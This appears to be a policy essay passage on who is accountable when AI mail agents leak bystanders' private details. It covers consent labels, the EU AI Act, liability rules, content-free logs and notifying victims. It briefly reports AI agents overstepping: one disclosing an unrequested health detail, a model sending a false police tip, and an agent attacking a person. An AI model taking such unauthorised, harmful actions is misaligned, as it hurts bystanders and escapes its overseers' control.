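A label for messages would therefore need to be backed by law, or at least by a commitment from the large providers. Senders should also choose when to use it. If every mail program attached it automatically, Maya's agent would learn as little from it as from the standard confidentiality footer. But if Daniel attached it to one message in fifty, it would be good evidence that he wrote that message in confidence, and a provider whose software had read the label could hardly deny having notice.

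The label shouldn't stop Maya's agent from reading the message. She is entitled to read her own mail with whatever tools she likes, and if labels could block the agent, someone sending her threats could hide them from the tool she relies on because she can't see well. A limit on sharing also needs an exception for emergencies. Labels can't help Tom, because Priya wrote the message about him.

### Where agents escape the AI Act

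Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or the courts, and not to an agent that plans lunches. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make this limit harder to exploit. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant documents, and a disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if such uses remained feasible and foreseeable. The provider of a lunch-planning agent that can also sort job applications might therefore come under the stricter rules.

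Those rules would help Daniel somewhat. The provider would have to build in ways for people to oversee and stop the agent, register it in an EU database, and report serious incidents. The employer would have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor its operation, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. But *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to use the oversight measures that providers design. According to the paper, stop buttons also may not work well for agents, because somebody has to foresee when to press them, and an agent may already have done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

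The high-risk duties don't start until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, Maya won't count as a deployer if she uses the agent privately. Daniel won't have a right under the Act to an explanation of the leak, because that right covers only certain decisions about a person, and nobody decided anything about him when the agent attached his message.

The companies that make the most capable models have separate duties, set out in a voluntary code, whether or not a particular agent is high-risk. The code names four risks that every such company must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A privacy risk counts only if the company can trace it to the model's advanced capabilities and it has a large effect across the EU, so exposing one person's medication would not qualify. According to *Regulating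 AI Agents*, 24 providers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, which makes Muse, has not signed it.

### Who should pay for the leak

The provider is in the best position to prevent this kind of leak, because one improvement to the model protects the people whose details appear in every mailbox it handles. The employer could have given the agent access to less mail or turned on a check of outgoing messages. Maya could have read the draft, but the agent would save her little time if she had to read every one. Both companies can insure themselves and spread the cost over many users, while a serious claim could ruin Maya.

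| Rule | Who would pay Daniel | What he would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, most likely the employer or the provider | That they owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates |
| Strict liability | The company that the rule names, however careful it was | That the agent disclosed his information and that this caused his loss |
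| Vicarious liability | The employer, as if the agent were a member of staff | That the disclosure would be a wrong if an employee made it, and that the agent was doing the employer's work |

Negligence is the hardest rule for Daniel to use. He would need test results and settings that only the companies have, and each company can blame another. Cheong and colleagues point out that few of the companies leave traceable evidence of what they contributed, which makes causation hard to prove. Many legal systems also rarely compensate purely financial losses, such as a missed bonus, in negligence claims.

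Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the EU has recently extended this rule to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Unfortunately for Daniel, the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and lost data. Its preamble states that a privacy violation or a purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. The Commission also proposed a law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025. Data protection law suits Daniel better, because a controller that broke the rules must pay for the harm unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

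Vicarious liability is attractive because the employer is easy to find. Cheong and colleagues argue that the doctrine doesn't fit AI deployments, so a legislature would probably have to extend it. Some regulators already take a view similar to vicarious liability in their own fields. In DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of Britain's competition authority says businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. The rule works poorly at home, where Maya would count as the employer.

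When an agent makes a disclosure that nobody asked for, the fairest rule is probably to hold the company that runs it strictly liable. The company could then recover the money from the model's maker if the model was at fault, and Maya would be liable only for what she ordered or approved. Because companies might respond by making agents withhold every health detail, even a necessary one like the nut allergy, the rule should cover only details that the recipient didn't need. That brings back some argument about what was reasonable, but Daniel could make his case from the email alone, without seeing inside the system.

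No liability rule works if victims don't find out they were harmed. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and leak something in 100 of them, costing a bystander $2,000 each time. Checking outgoing messages costs 5 cents a task and stops 80 of the leaks, so it prevents $160,000 of harm for $50,000. A company that had to compensate every victim would buy the check. But if only one victim in 50 finds out and claims successfully, the check saves the company about $3,200 in compensation, so it won't buy it. Almost a third of victims would have to claim successfully for the check to pay for itself.

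The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed in 1998 that courts multiply damages to make up for harms that never lead to a claim. If only one leak in 50 led to a claim, Daniel would get $100,000 for a $2,000 loss. Courts seldom go that far, and the money would do nothing for the other 49 people. It seems better to help more of them find out that their data leaked.

### Tracing agents without building more files

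A log detailed enough to prove the leak may contain a second copy of Daniel's message, and technicians and auditors he has never met would be able to read it. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, since the records that support accountability can themselves amount to surveillance. They suggest testing each design by asking whether everyone, from developers to courts, can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Their list mentions "affected users", and it should also include bystanders like Daniel.

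**Logs without content** solve much of this. Emails normally carry an identifying code, the Message-ID, which is usually the same in the sender's and recipient's copies. The log could record that code, the time, the task and the address of anyone the agent wrote to, but none of the text. Daniel could find the code in his sent mail, and the employer could use it to check whether the agent had opened his message before writing to the restaurant. The employer could then find the agent's email in Maya's sent folder.

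But if anyone could make such a check, it would work as a read receipt. A man Maya had stopped answering could use it to learn whether her agent had opened his messages. The company should therefore investigate only when there is some sign of harm, and tell Daniel no more than what it disclosed about him and to whom. Tom has no Message-ID to offer, so someone would have to search other people's mail for his name.

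Short retention can also erase evidence before anyone looks for it. Anthropic found its model's false police tip in its logs 72 days after the model sent it, and Daniel noticed something wrong after six weeks. If the companies had deleted everything after 30 days, the records of both incidents would already have been gone. A reasonable compromise is to delete copied text within days, keep log entries without content for about a year, and suspend deletion when someone complains.

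Notifying everyone mentioned in Maya's mailbox would be worse than notifying nobody. If her mail mentions 3,000 people, most would ignore the notice, and a few would learn things she has a right to keep private. For example, if she has been writing to a divorce lawyer and her husband receives a notice that an agent has processed his data in legal correspondence, he would learn about the divorce before she told him.

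It makes more sense to notify people individually only after a serious leak, which is the GDPR's approach. But this lets the company responsible for the leak decide how serious it was. A fixed trigger, such as any health detail sent to an outsider who didn't need it, would leave the company less discretion. The notice would reveal to Daniel that Maya uses an agent, but that seems justified because it would also tell him who knows about his medication.

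A public register could list products instead of users, so it would expose no one. Each entry would name the provider, its contact point for non-users and the refusal labels its agent respects. The closest existing example is the EU's database of high-risk systems, but its law enforcement and migration entries are not public, and most mailbox agents won't be in it. A register only helps people who already know which product to look up, so it works best together with identifiers.

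### The cost objection

*Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine agents' main attraction, which is that they work on their own. Small developers could add that a large company can easily afford a complaints team and an annual audit but they can't, so rules meant to restrain companies like Meta would protect those companies from competition.

Some of these measures add little burden. If an agent takes twenty actions a day and each log entry needs 200 bytes, a year of entries takes up about 1.5 megabytes, less than many photographs. Companies also need identifiers and logs to find faults and detect intruders, which is why NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend agent identities without mentioning bystanders. Handling complaints is an expense, but it grows with the number of people who have something to complain about. Without a complaints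 process, people like Daniel bear the losses from leaks.

The objection is stronger for audits and other duties with fixed costs. Lawmakers could impose those only on providers with many users, and place the remaining duties on whoever runs an agent instead of on volunteers who publish free code. These duties would still be hard to enforce against people like the anonymous deployer whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, because someone who runs an agent on his own machine can leave out the identifier and delete the log. The sites where such agents publish are easier to regulate, and they could require every agent-run account to have a human contact who replies.
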